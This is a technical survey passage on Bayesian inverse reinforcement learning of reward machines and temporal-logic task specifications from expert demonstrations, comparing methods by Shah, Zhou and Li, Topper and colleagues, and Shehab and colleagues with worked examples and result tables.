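In the paper's example, a robot assigns probability 0.7 to the formula "visit the office" and 0.3 to "get coffee, then visit the office". The plan for the most likely formula goes straight to the office and has an expected reward of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The minimum-regret plan gets coffee first, which satisfies both formulas, so its expected reward is 1.

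A plan can also hedge by omitting a step. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, a 2020 follow-up, has an example with the same 0.3 and 0.7 split over two table-setting formulas. The best plan is to place the plate, then the bowl, and not to place the fork.

To compute the plan, Shah and colleagues run the automata for all the formulas side by side and use the weighted average of their rewards. This is the averaged reward machine from the first section. Its size stayed manageable here because the formulas share most of their clauses, so most combinations of nodes can never occur. The posterior from 30 demonstrations contained 25 formulas, and the combined automaton had 3,025 nodes, compared with 193 for the MAP formula alone.

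The true formula was the fourth most probable of the 25. Shah and colleagues trained a robot arm on each plan and recorded 20 physical runs and 20,000 simulated ones. They also tested a compromise that adds formulas in order of decreasing probability until their total probability reaches $1 - \delta$.

| Plan | Formulas used | Physical runs that broke a rule | Simulated runs that broke a rule | Different placement orders in simulation |
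|---|---|---|---|---|
| most likely | 1 | 8 of 20 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| compromise, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 0 of 20 | 13 | 4,882 |
| compromise, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 0 of 20 | 5 | 4,253 |
| minimum regret | 25 | 0 of 20 | 3 | 1,962 |

The MAP formula lacked one of the true ordering constraints, and the robot broke the rules in about half its runs, as it would if it ordered two pieces at random. Adding the next two formulas nearly eliminated the violations, even though neither was the true formula. A plan that satisfies several formulas obeys every constraint in any of them, so only one formula needs to contain the missing constraint.

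The minimum-regret robot showed less variety, using fewer than 2,000 of the 6,720 valid ways to set this table. It also obeys constraints that are probably spurious, since the reward doesn't penalize extra caution. In the coffee example, the robot would fetch coffee even if the probability that anyone wanted it were 0.001. A penalty per step, as in the junction example, would make it stop hedging against very improbable formulas.

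### A drawn machine with blank rewards

The dinner table task has only two outcomes, pass and fail. In many tasks, a designer knows the stages well but not how much reward each should earn, and bad values can ruin an otherwise sound machine. For this case, *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022) lets the designer draw the machine and leave the reward values blank.

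Zhou and Li's tasks come from MiniGrid, a set of small gridworlds with doors, keys and boxes, in which the agent sees at most the 7 × 7 tiles in front of it. In the task KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key hidden in a room, unlock another room, drop the key and pick up a target. The environment gives a reward only at the end. Their machine has nodes for "before finding the key", "before unlocking" and "after unlocking", and eight blank rewards for events such as picking up the key or opening a door.

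The machine is "symbolic" because its transitions can carry formulas over the whole trajectory, whereas an ordinary reward machine reads one label at a time. KeyCorridor needs such formulas to reward opening doors. The agent must open doors to find the key, but a fixed reward per opening would let it collect reward forever by opening and closing them. The machine therefore counts the openings, caps their total reward at the value of finding the key, and subtracts the reward already given from that value. An ordinary reward machine cannot keep an unbounded count.

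The designer can also constrain the blanks. For instance, the designer can require the rewards for picking up the key and for dropping it unused to sum to zero or less, so that the agent gains nothing by repeating these actions. The constraints define the prior, which is uniform over the values that satisfy them and zero elsewhere.

The values were hard to choose by hand. Agents trained on an ordinary machine with plausible hand-set rewards achieved nothing in 5 million steps. Adding the counters helped, changing two of the values helped more, and the inferred values worked best.

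### The levels of the model

Zhou and Li's model has three levels:

1. The blanks take values $h$, which turn the drawing into a complete machine $l$.
2. The machine pays a reward at each step of a trajectory. The model adds Gaussian noise to these payments to get a "stochastic reward" $f$.
3. Given $f$, the model predicts whether each step came from the expert or from an artificial agent with policy $\pi_A$.

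The observed data are the labels at the third level, "expert" or "agent". The probability of "expert" is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi_A(a \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the agent takes an action with probability 0.25 and the expert takes it with probability 0.75. If both supply equally many steps, three quarters of these steps are the expert's. The formula gives $D = 0.75$ when $e^{f} = 0.75$, so the best $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's action probability. The learner looks for it by maximising the discriminative objective

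$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \ln D(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\Big[\sum_t \ln\big(1 - D(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The learner trains one agent alongside the inference and determines which rewards separate that agent from the expert. This replaces the Boltzmann likelihood of the earlier sections and avoids solving a planning problem for each candidate machine. Training the agent requires interaction with the environment, which DISS and Shah's sampler do not need.

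The machine cannot easily play the part of $f$ itself. Its conditions switch on and off abruptly, so the objective has no useful gradient in the blanks, and it needs whole trajectories where $D$ works step by step. Zhou and Li therefore add a neural network that also outputs a reward. It serves for importance sampling, which means drawing samples from a convenient distribution in place of an awkward one and correcting for the difference. They draw the stochastic rewards around the network's output, and the correction becomes a penalty proportional to

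$$\sum_t \big(l(\tau_t) - f_\theta(\tau_t)\big)^2,$$

where $\tau_t$ is the trajectory up to step $t$, $l(\tau_t)$ the machine's payment and $f_\theta(\tau_t)$ the network's.

The network learns to distinguish the expert from the agent while keeping its rewards close to those the machine could give with some setting of its blanks. The values of the blanks are fitted to the network's rewards by regression. For example, if the reward for unlocking a door is a single blank and the network's average reward on those steps is 0.6, the best value for the blank is 0.6, unless a constraint rules it out.

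A second network, the sampler, represents the current belief about each blank as a Gaussian. In every round, the agent trains on the machine with its blanks set to the means. The learner then draws several sets of values from the sampler, runs the completed machines on the recorded trajectories, updates the reward network, and shifts the sampler towards the values with the smaller squared error. The learner also penalises means that violate the designer's constraints.

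The Gaussian approximates the posterior with a single peak and treats the blanks as independent. If the data determined only the sum of two rewards, those rewards would be negatively correlated in the true posterior, and the Gaussian could not represent that. The agents also train only on the mean, so the experiments test a point estimate.

### From small maps to large ones

Zhou and Li learned values for the blanks on small maps, usually from ten demonstrations, and then used the completed machines to train new agents on larger maps.

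| Task | What the agent has to do | Blanks | Map for learning | Larger maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | pick up a key, unlock a door, reach a goal | 5 | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 |
| KeyCorridor | find a key, unlock a room, drop the key, pick up a target | 8 | 7 × 7 | 10 × 10 and 16 × 16 |
| ObstructedMaze | find keys in boxes, move balls that block doors, pick up a target | 12 | 2 rooms | 9 rooms |

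On all three small maps, agents trained with the completed machines reached higher returns in fewer steps than agents trained with only the environment's own reward. Returns stayed near zero for two standard IRL methods that used the same kind of neural reward but no machine. On the larger maps, agents trained with the completed machines again learned much faster than those without.

The comparison with standard IRL favors the machine-based learner, because a designer had already built the task's structure into its machine. A fairer test of the inference is to keep the machine and fill its blanks at random within the constraints. On the 16 × 16 DoorKey map, agents with random values made some progress, but far less than those with inferred values. On a larger KeyCorridor map, agents with random values made none. So the demonstrations helped, at least where the task was hard.

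The demonstrations contributed only a little information, however. With one demonstration instead of ten, the method still reached an average return of 0.8 in DoorKey and KeyCorridor and 0.7 in ObstructedMaze, without needing many more steps. Because so few numbers are unknown, the drawing and the constraints already provide most of what the learner needs. Without the constraints, DoorKey took longer and the other two tasks failed. Constraining only the signs of the rewards worked about as well as using the full set of constraints, and it worked faster in KeyCorridor, probably because the stricter constraints had excluded some good values.

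These results measure how well a machine trains agents. Many sets of reward values may do that equally well, so the results do not show that the inferred rewards match what the expert was pursuing.

### When the true task lies outside

Shah's method uses a template to fix the kinds of rule and infers the structure, with no reward values to learn, whereas Zhou and Li fix the structure and infer the reward values. Each posterior is conditional on what its designer fixed. If that is wrong, the consequences depend on whether the assumed form is too rigid or too loose.

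When a form is too rigid, its poor fit to the demonstrations can reveal the problem. Shah and colleagues did not try the single-chain prior on the task with five points, three of which have a fixed order, because that prior cannot express the task. If they had, and the agent chose among the valid orders at random, each valid order would have appeared in about one demonstration out of 20. Any complete ordering would therefore have been violated by at least about 95% of the demonstrations. The posterior would still have settled on one complete ordering, but anyone who checked it against the demonstrations would have noticed the mismatch.

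If the form is too loose, the check reveals nothing. In the recharging task, a robot must dry off after any contact with water. The template cannot express this rule because its rules apply from the start of the episode, and none can begin when the robot gets wet. The learner would drop "always visit a drying tile" because it fails the demonstrations that stay dry, and would conclude that the task is to recharge and avoid lava. Every successful demonstration satisfies that formula, so the posterior would concentrate on it and the robot would recharge while wet.

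The coffee machine shows a milder version of this problem. The template has only the strict ordering, in which visiting the office before getting the coffee makes the task fail permanently. If the expert never visits the office early, the demonstrations fit the strict formula perfectly. The error matters only when a robot enters the office early by accident, because under the strict formula it then has no reason to fetch the coffee.

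When a designer draws the machine, design choices can matter in ways that the first map does not reveal. Zhou and Li drew three machines for ObstructedMaze. After each unlocked door, the machine that did best on the two-room map cancelled the rewards it had given since the previous door and rewarded only the steps that had led to the new one. The other two machines lacked this feature and did better on the nine-room map. Zhou and Li suggest that the first machine's rewards became too sparse in the larger maze. Their inference could not have corrected this, because it only compares reward values within a single machine.

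Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that the user has to supply a new structure for every task, and that the formalism is more powerful than necessary. If rewards can depend on the whole trajectory, the nodes are in theory not needed. Their own machines test the current state directly, without event labels, and a learner finds the nodes and transitions too. But the learner relies on comparing the machine's rewards with rewards from the environment, which someone with only recordings of an expert does not have.

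### Recent successors

Later work on learning formulas from demonstrations mostly does not compute posteriors. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a 2026 review, still cites the 2018 paper and work by Chou and colleagues as its examples of learning LTL from demonstrations. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) allow for corrupted recordings. For each recording, they consider every history that differs from it in at most $k$ places. They then look for the shortest formula that fits at least one history in each group, up to a set share of exceptions. Their method returns a single formula and does not assign probabilities to alternatives.

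Language models have begun to take over the designer's role in creating reward machines and reward programs. *ARM-FM* (2025) prompts a foundation model to generate a reward machine from a description of the task in words and images, so it needs no demonstrations. *GRACE* (2025) gives demonstrations to a code-writing model and improves the resulting reward programs by evolutionary search.

The method most similar to Zhou and Li's is FLORA, from *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). A language model writes the structure of a reward program, and a numerical search fills in its thresholds and weights from five video demonstrations. The language model can then revise the structure, which Zhou and Li's learner could not do. On a real robot arm, the same learned reward still worked when the objects, their positions and the camera angle changed.

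FLORA searches for numerical values with Bayesian optimisation. "Bayesian" here describes how the search chooses the next values to try, using a probabilistic model of how well different values score. The search returns the best values it finds, so the user gets one program and no estimate of how many others would have explained the five demonstrations equally well.

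## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning over whole reward machines

Shah's template cannot express numeric rewards, and a designer must draw the machine before Zhou and Li's learner can be used. Topper and colleagues infer the transitions and rewards together from the expert's behaviour alone, but they fix the number of nodes, the event labels and the list of possible reward values in advance. Their search returns a single machine.

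### Counting the tables

Each hypothesis is a reward machine's table, stored as two matrices with a row for each of the $n$ nodes and a column for each of the $m$ labels. Each entry of $t$ is the next node, and each entry of $r$ is the reward, one of $G$ known values. The demonstrations are the triples of state, label history and action from the first section, and the likelihood is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities given there.

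Besides the all-zero machine, Topper and colleagues exclude any machine with a node that no label sequence reaches, because such a machine is equivalent to a smaller one.

With two nodes, two labels and rewards of 0 or 1, there are $4^4 = 256$ tables. A valid machine needs at least one transition from the initial node to the other node, which leaves 12 of the 16 transition matrices, and at least one nonzero reward, which leaves 15 of the 16 reward matrices. This gives $12 \times 15 = 180$ valid machines. In 36 of them, both nodes give the same reward for each label, so the memory has no effect on the rewards.

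The full coffee task has four labels (coffee, office, decoration and plain floor) and three nodes, which gives $6^{12}$ tables, or about 2.2 billion. Removing invalid tables and counting those that differ only in node numbering as one leaves about a billion machines. Each needs its own planning run, so the learner has to search rather than evaluate them all.

In their abstract, Topper and colleagues claim a favourable comparison with an existing method for pass-or-fail tasks, the 2017 lattice search from the recharging robot example, but they never ran that search. They argue that it would take weeks or months of computing because it has to compare every pair of candidates, and there are trillions of pairs. This is a fair argument against the 2017 method, but DISS does not need a list of candidates and would have been harder to beat.

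### A prior on single entries

Early experiments used a uniform prior. Topper and colleagues then found it useful to favour entries where nothing happens, meaning that the machine stays in its node and pays nothing. Let $p_r$ be the prior probability that an entry pays zero and $p_t$ the probability that it leads back to its own node. A machine with $i$ zero rewards and $j$ self-transitions has the prior

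$$P(R) \propto p_r^{\,i}\left(\frac{1-p_r}{G-1}\right)^{nm-i} p_t^{\,j}\left(\frac{1-p_t}{n-1}\right)^{nm-j}.$$

They set $p_r = 3/4$ and $p_t = 3/5$. With two reward values, an entry gives zero reward with probability 3/4 and the other value with probability 1/4. With three nodes, an entry keeps the machine at the same node with probability 3/5 and moves it to each of the other two with probability 1/5. Each nonzero reward or move to a particular new node is therefore one third as likely as the default, which lowers the log probability by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ nats.

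The coffee machine from the first section has three departures: two transitions and one reward. No valid three-node machine has fewer, so it ties with 107 others for the highest prior. The full task adds decorations, and stepping on one ends the task whether or not the agent is carrying coffee. This adds two departures, which lowers the log prior by 2.2 nats.

The penalty depends on the size of the problem. With four nodes and three reward values, the same settings give a penalty of 1.5 nats for a transition to another node and 1.8 nats for a particular non-zero reward.

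These amounts are small compared with the effect of the likelihood. Topper and colleagues use $\alpha = 50$ throughout. If the expert has two actions whose values differ by 0.1 under a candidate machine, the worse action has probability $1/(1+e^5)$, or 0.7%. An expert who takes it lowers the candidate's log-likelihood by about 5 nats. One such move outweighs four departures, and the recordings contain thousands of moves.

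### Choosing α in practice

A lower α would weaken the likelihood, but Topper and colleagues warn that machines with a worse fit to the data can then overtake the true one. In a constructed example of this, the expert's choice is always better than the alternative by 0.1 under machine A. Under machine B, it is better by 0.5 half of the time and worse by 0.1 the other half.

| Average log-likelihood per decision (nats) | Machine A | Machine B |
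|---|---|---|
| α = 50 | −0.007 | −2.5 |
| α = 1 | −0.644 | −0.609 |

At α = 50, machine A wins easily, because B implies that the expert makes a mistake at every other decision. At α = 1, the model gives mistakes a substantial probability, so the large gaps in B's favour outweigh the frequent small mistakes, and B leads by 35 nats over 1,000 decisions.

Topper and colleagues advise raising α if the best machine from a trial run fits the demonstrations poorly. If the search then gets stuck, they advise starting it at a higher temperature and cooling it more slowly.

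The coefficient α has no meaning until the learner fixes the reward scale. According to *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), none of the axiom systems that lead to the Boltzmann model determines α.

A calibration task with known rewards can supply a starting value. If the expert picks the worse of two actions in a fraction $x$ of cases, and the values differ by $g$, then

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{1-x}{x}.$$

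An error rate of 5% at a gap of 0.1 gives α ≈ 29.

The length of the task matters too, because discounting shrinks the differences in value between moves far from the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a move that wastes two steps lowers the discounted return by 0.14 when a reward of 1 is four steps away. An expert with α = 50 is then about 1,000 times as likely to make the right move as the wasteful one. When the reward is thirty steps away, the loss is 0.009 and the right move is only about 1.6 times as likely. A single coefficient thus describes an expert who is careful near the goal and nearly indifferent far from it, which may not suit a person who plans the whole trip in advance.

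### Annealing with half the posterior tempered

The search is a form of simulated annealing, as in DISS, but it moves directly between tables. It starts from a random machine $R_1$ and proposes a neighbour $R_2$. The standard rule accepts the neighbour with probability

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{P(D \mid R_2)\,P(R_2)}{P(D \mid R_1)\,P(R_1)}\right)^{1/T}\right),$$

where the temperature $T$ falls during the run.

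Topper and colleagues first defined a neighbour as a machine that differs in one entry, but the search got stuck. In the coffee task, suppose the current machine rewards reaching the office with or without coffee, and getting coffee leaves it in the same node. If the search redirects "coffee" to a node that gives no reward, the expert's trip to the coffee maker forfeits the reward, and the machine fits the demonstrations much worse. If the search instead removes the only reward, the machine becomes the all-zero one, which is invalid. The search has to change several entries together to reach the machine that requires coffee.

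In the final version, each entry of both matrices changes to a random value with probability $p$, and at least one entry always changes. In the coffee task, which has 24 entries, $p$ falls from 1/2 to 1/12, so about half of the entries change at first and two change on average by the end.

The temperature in the coffee task starts at 100,000. The search multiplies it by 0.96 every five proposals, so it reaches its floor of 300 after about 715 of the 1,000 proposals. Ignoring the prior, a neighbour whose log-likelihood is 1,000 nats lower has a 99% chance of acceptance at the start and less than 4% at the floor.

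The standard rule would also temper the prior. In the recharging task the floor is 200, and $3^{1/200}$ is about 1.006, so the price of a departure would all but vanish. Topper and colleagues therefore temper only the likelihood:

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{P(D \mid R_2)}{P(D \mid R_1)}\right)^{1/T}\frac{P(R_2)}{P(R_1)}\right).$$

At very high temperatures the search now wanders among machines that the prior favours, and the demonstrations gain influence as it cools.

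Dividing a log-likelihood by 200 has the same effect as counting each decision as 1/200 of a decision. The recharging demonstrations contain 1,000 episodes of 25 steps, so up to 25,000 decisions count as about 125. The move that lowered a candidate's log-likelihood by 5 nats now lowers it by 0.025, and it takes 44 such moves to outweigh one departure.

Tempering changes only how much better a machine's fit to the demonstrations must be to outweigh the prior. Unlike a low α, it leaves the ranking of machines by fit the same at every temperature.

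The temperature never falls to 1, and the search picks its final answer by the same tempered score, with $T$ at its minimum. The result is a MAP estimate for $P(D \mid R)^{1/T}P(R)$, which differs from the posterior in Bayes' rule. The method tempers the likelihood to keep the search moving and preserve some of the prior's influence. Tempering can also be defended statistically, because Bayes' rule would treat 25,000 moves as independent draws from exactly the right model of the expert, and few experts fit a model that well. But the method doesn't base the amount of tempering on how wrong the expert model is.

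### Three gridworlds

The first test is the recharging robot's world, for which three nodes are enough if reaching a recharge tile or lava ends the task. The second is the coffee task with decorations, where each move has a 10% chance of slipping sideways. In the third, "multi-coffee", one coffee maker brews weak coffee, worth 1 at the office, and another brews strong coffee, worth 2. The first and third worlds have no slips.

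For each task, Topper and colleagues ran the search three times and kept the machine with the highest score. They then computed the best policy for that machine and measured the true reward that policy earned over 100 episodes.

| | Recharging | Coffee | Multi-coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Labels, including plain floor | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Distinct valid machines (approx.) | $2 \times 10^{11}$ | $10^9$ | $6 \times 10^{20}$ |
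| Episodes × steps | 1,000 × 25 | 100 × 100 | 300 × 100 |
| Proposals per run | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Starting temperature | 500,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Final temperature | 200 | 300 | 50 |
| Decisions after tempering, at most | 125 | 33 | 600 |
| Expert's average reward | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Learner's average reward | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |

In the coffee task, the learner recovered the true machine exactly, after 3,000 proposals in a space of a billion.

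In the multi-coffee task, the inferred machine correctly assigned a reward of 2 to strong coffee and 1 to weak coffee, which no pass-or-fail method could represent. One transition was wrong. If the agent steps on a decoration while carrying strong coffee, the true machine ends the task, but the inferred machine moves to the node for weak coffee. This error doesn't affect an agent that can walk around every decoration. It could matter if the agent sometimes slips, because the learner would treat stepping on a decoration as a loss of 1 when the real loss is 2.

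The machine inferred for the recharging task achieved a perfect score despite containing an error. It rewards recharging and gives no reward for lava, but it also wrongly rewards recharging while wet. The best route on this map has no water, so the error does not lower the score. Topper and colleagues explain that the expert rarely got wet, so the demonstrations gave little evidence for the rule against recharging while wet.

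Tempering probably made this worse because it discounts rare evidence as heavily as common evidence. The drying rule needs at least two departures, one transition into a "wet" node and one out of it. If each decision by a wet robot provides 5 nats of evidence before tempering, the learner needs 88 such decisions to offset the 2.2 nats. Without tempering, one would be enough. The 2017 learner recovered the rule from five demonstrations, but a human had chosen them to convey the rule, and the grammar allowed only 930 candidates.

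### How the learner can beat its teacher

In two tasks, the learner obtained more reward than the expert, even though it learned only from the expert's behaviour. This is possible because the Boltzmann model treats scattered mistakes as noise, so the learner can infer what the expert was trying to do and do it without the noise.

Suppose a route has 20 places where a wrong step ends the task, and the expert errs at each with probability 2%. The expert then completes the route 67% of the time. At each place, 98% of the recordings show the right step, so the inferred reward favours it, and a learner that always takes the best action completes the route every time. A learner that copied the expert's action frequencies would complete it 67% of the time, as the expert does.

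This works only for mistakes that vary. If an expert always makes the same wrong turn, the learner can't tell that it was a mistake, and the best explanation is a reward for turning there.

The multi-coffee result is clear, since 2.0 is the highest possible score and the expert scored far below it. The coffee result is weaker because, with 100 episodes each and at most one delivery per episode, the gap between 0.55 and 0.68 is just under two standard errors. The learner should still do better than the expert, since it had the exact machine and an optimal policy for it, and 0.68 is probably close to the best possible score given slips.

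The scores compare policies on the map where the expert gave the demonstrations, so they are a weak test of the inferred machine. The recharging machine scored 1.0 even though it was missing a rule. Running the learner on a second map with water on the best route would have exposed the omission.

### One machine and no width

The output does not show which table entries the demonstrations determined. In the multi-coffee machine, the prior assigns equal probability to the right and wrong destinations for the decoration, because both lead to another node. If the demonstrations also fit both equally well, the posterior probability should be split equally between them. But the search replaces its current best machine only with a strictly better one, so it returns whichever of the two it found first.

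Murjani and Patel note that the method has no guarantee that the demonstrations identify the machine, or that the posterior narrows around the true machine as data accumulate.

As the first section explained, a learner cannot average the machines' tables but can average their predictions. Pfau, Bartlett and Wood did this in *Probabilistic Deterministic Infinite Automata* (2010) for automata that generate text. Each node has its own probabilities for the next letter, and that letter determines the next node. They trained on 100 sentences from *Alice in Wonderland* and tested on 50 others. Averaging over thousands of sampled automata gave a perplexity (roughly, the effective number of choices for the next letter) of 5.13, against 5.46 for the single MAP automaton. The difference in log-likelihood over the 3,891 test letters is about 240 nats. On mouse DNA, with 150,000 letters of training data,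 both methods had a perplexity of 3.72.

So averaging helped when data were scarce relative to the number of nodes, as they usually are with only a few demonstrations. But predicting letters is a different problem from choosing actions, so the gain may not be the same size.

To sample from the true posterior, the learner would have to run at temperature 1, where the search tends to get stuck. Parallel tempering, which Topper and colleagues mention as a possible improvement, addresses this by running several chains at different temperatures and occasionally letting them swap machines. The hotter chains explore more widely, and the chain at temperature 1 supplies the posterior samples.

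### When the number of nodes is unknown

Topper and colleagues give the learner the true $n$ and call this a limitation. If $n$ is too small, no table can express the task. If it is too large, the search still has to use the extra nodes, because every node must be reachable.

The simplest remedy is to run the search for several values of $n$ and compare the scores. The prior already penalises larger machines. In a task with four labels, a fourth node where nothing happens adds four entries, each with probability $3/4 \times 3/5 = 0.45$, which lowers the log prior by 3.2 nats. Redirecting one transition to that node lowers it by another 1.5 nats. However, Topper and colleagues never normalised their prior across sizes, since only ratios between machines of the same size mattered. The posterior probability of $n$ also depends on how many good machines of that size there are, which the best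 score doesn't measure.

For very small machines, a learner can avoid the search. Murjani and Patel computed exact posteriors by listing every transition structure with up to three nodes over two observations. There are 229 of these, made up of 1 with one node, 12 with two and 216 with three. They put the practical limit at five nodes, where there are 160,675 structures. Their uniform prior over the 229 structures favors larger machines, giving 94% of the probability to those with three nodes.

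They also tested restricting the list with a verbal description, such as "history matters". When a wrong description received all the prior weight, it permanently excluded the true hypothesis, but the posterior recovered if any share of the prior was reserved for the full list. Fixing $n$ too low also excludes the truth, and giving larger machines a small prior probability would allow the same recovery.

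Topper and colleagues suggest reversible-jump sampling, a version of MCMC that moves between models of different sizes. *Bayesian inference for continuous-time hidden Markov models* (2021) uses it for a related problem, in which the number of hidden states is unknown. Its sampler alternates between steps that split one hidden state or merge two and steps that update the remaining parameters with the number of states fixed.

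For a reward machine, a split could copy a node with its whole row and divide the transitions that led to it between the two copies. For example, the sampler could start from a machine that rewards reaching the office with or without coffee, and split the waiting node into two copies, with "coffee" leading from the first to the second. Both copies still give the reward at the office, so the machine behaves as before, and the split lowers the prior probability without changing the likelihood. To get the machine that requires coffee, the sampler then only has to change what happens when the agent reaches the office from the first copy.

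The acceptance rule needs a correction because a node with $c$ incoming transitions can split in $2^c$ ways, while merging the two resulting nodes reverses any of these splits. *Automating Involutive MCMC using Probabilistic and Differentiable Programming* (2020) describes the general method, in which models have continuous parameters and each move must match their dimensions in both directions. If rewards come from a finite list, every entry in the machine is discrete, so the correction only requires counting the ways to make each move.

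Pfau and colleagues put no upper limit on the number of nodes. In their prior, each symbol has its own distribution over next nodes, and all these distributions share a template, so transitions tend to lead to nodes that many other transitions already lead to. On data from three small artificial grammars with up to seven nodes, the average number of inferred nodes approached the true number as the amount of data grew.

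Part of this prior suits reward machines well. In the coffee task, reaching a decoration ends the task from either working node. Under a prior that ties transitions with the same label, the second of these transitions lowers the log prior less than the first, whereas under Topper's prior each lowers it by 1.1 nats.

The sampler is harder to reuse. It can handle infinitely many nodes because the probability of a text depends only on the transitions that the text uses, so the sampler can leave the rest undecided until it needs them. But an expert's actions also depend on the transitions the expert avoids. The coffee recordings may never show anyone entering the office without coffee, yet whether the trip to the coffee maker makes sense depends on the reward for doing so. A learner can leave a transition and its reward undecided only if no plan in this world could reach that transition within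 the relevant time.

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) need only an upper bound on $n$ and look for the smallest machine that reproduces the expert's policy. They work from the policy itself and use no prior or posterior.

### Faster samplers and their limits

Every proposal in Topper and colleagues' search requires a full planning run, so the multi-coffee task takes 30,000 runs. They point out that the likelihood needs $Q$-values only for the situations in the demonstrations, so a planner that estimated just those would save time.

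For ordinary rewards, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid planning altogether. Going from rewards to $Q$-values means solving the whole task, but the reverse takes one step:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The ValueWalk sampler proposes $Q$-values and computes the rewards they imply, then uses the $Q$-values for the likelihood and the rewards for the prior. On a grid with 144 states, it took 0.77 seconds per effective sample (a measure that discounts samples too similar to earlier ones), compared with 246 seconds for Ramachandran and Amir's original sampler.

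The trick does not carry over directly to reward machines because it needs as many $Q$-values as rewards. In the 108-cell building with three nodes and four actions, the product MDP has 1,296 $Q$-values, while the machine has only 12 rewards. Almost any choice of 1,296 $Q$-values implies different rewards for two plain cells in the same node, which no reward machine can assign.

A smaller speed-up from the same experiments would fit better. When Bajgar and colleagues added gradients to the original sampler, its running time on the 144-state grid fell from 246 to 18 seconds. This version still plans for each proposal, but it samples the rewards themselves. If the reward values were unknown real numbers, a learner could use it to sample the 12 rewards and make separate random moves for the transitions.

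Bajgar and colleagues' newer method, QVIRL (2026), replaces sampling with a fitted Gaussian approximation and scales to Atari games played from raw pixels. On 100 random gridworlds, its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for an earlier method of the same type. QVIRL could estimate the uncertainty about rewards within one structure. But a Gaussian has only one peak, so it cannot spread its probability over several transition tables.

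Reliable uncertainty estimates matter most when the learner can ask the expert questions. Topper and colleagues propose asking the expert to act in the situation where the learner is least sure what the expert would do. In the recharging task, that might be when the agent is wet and next to a recharge tile. A machine with the drying rule and one without it predict different moves there, so one answer could help more in choosing between them than hundreds of recordings in which the expert stays dry. Their search returns only one machine, which is not enough to find this question, because finding it requires comparing the predictions of at least two plausible machines.

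*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the earlier variational method's uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing queries, and instead reran a full MCMC sampler after each new demonstration.

In tasks with memory, if the learner cannot place the expert in a situation directly and has to steer there, the first steps of an experiment may reveal nothing. For example, getting wet reveals nothing about the drying rule, but the steps after it do. In all four of Murjani and Patel's test environments, the first action of every experiment had an expected information gain of exactly zero. Choosing one action at a time by expected gain worked in two of the environments, while planning the whole experiment ahead worked in all four.

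## Patrolling and block stacking: which machines an expert's behaviour can tell apart

Shehab and colleagues enumerate all the machines that fit the expert's behaviour, whereas Topper and colleagues' search returns one. They first assume that the learner knows the expert's behaviour exactly, which removes any uncertainty from having too few demonstrations, and count the machines that fit. They then replace the exact behaviour with estimates from demonstrations.

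The running example is a patrol task on a 4-by-4 grid with four rooms, A to D. The agent has to visit the rooms in that order, and it sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. Each cell's event label is the letter of its room. The true machine has four nodes, $u_0$ to $u_3$, which record the room the agent has to visit next. A walk with the labels A, A, A, B, C ends in $u_3$, where the agent has to head for D.

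The expert is the soft planner from the recharging task, now with a discount factor of 0.9 and α = 1. It takes every action with nonzero probability, so unlimited recordings would eventually contain every label history possible in the world.

### Behaviour as a function of the label history

The expert knows which node it is in, but the learner sees only states, labels and actions. Shehab and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour with a prefix tree policy, which gives the expert's action probabilities for each state $s$ and each label history $\sigma$ that can lead there:

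$$\pi_{\text{tree}}(a \mid s, \sigma) = \pi\big(a \mid s, \delta_u^*(u_0, \sigma)\big).$$

Here $\delta_u^*(u_0, \sigma)$ is the node the machine reaches after reading all of $\sigma$, and $\pi$ is the expert's policy on the product MDP. In the coffee task, for example, the prefix tree policy at (4,6) favours left after the history "none" and down after "none, coffee, none".

Two machines are policy-equivalent in a labelled world if their optimal experts have the same prefix tree policy there. Because the expert is soft, equivalence requires the same action probabilities, not just the same best actions. If α is known, doubling every reward makes the expert more decisive, so the doubled machine is not equivalent to the original. Machines that give the same rewards for the same label histories are always policy-equivalent, but policy-equivalent machines may give different rewards.

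The method relies on the lemma that two label histories lead to different nodes if the expert acts differently after them in the same state. This holds because the expert's choice depends only on the state and the node, so the same node would have produced the same action probabilities. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example. The two histories at (4,6) are a negative example, and they rule out every machine with a single node.

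The lemma does not work in reverse. If the expert acts alike after two histories, they may still lead to different nodes.

The proof requires only that the expert's choices depend on the state and the node, not that the expert be rational, so the learner can look for the transitions without knowing α. However, an expert with habits irrelevant to the reward breaks this assumption. If a guard alternates between two equally good routes through room A, the learner will add nodes to track which route comes next, even though the reward doesn't depend on it.

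### How long the histories have to be

A SAT solver searches for machines consistent with all the negative examples. It has one yes-or-no variable for each combination of node, label and next node, and must choose exactly one next node for each node and label. For every negative example, it must also send the two histories to different nodes. The search starts with one node and adds another whenever no solution exists. If the task doesn't depend on how long the agent stays in a room, the learner can also require that repeating a label never moves the machine again. In the patrol task, this cuts the negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from seven seconds to less than one. Once the learner has the transitions, it recovers the rewards with a method for ordinary IRL from *Learning true objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024).

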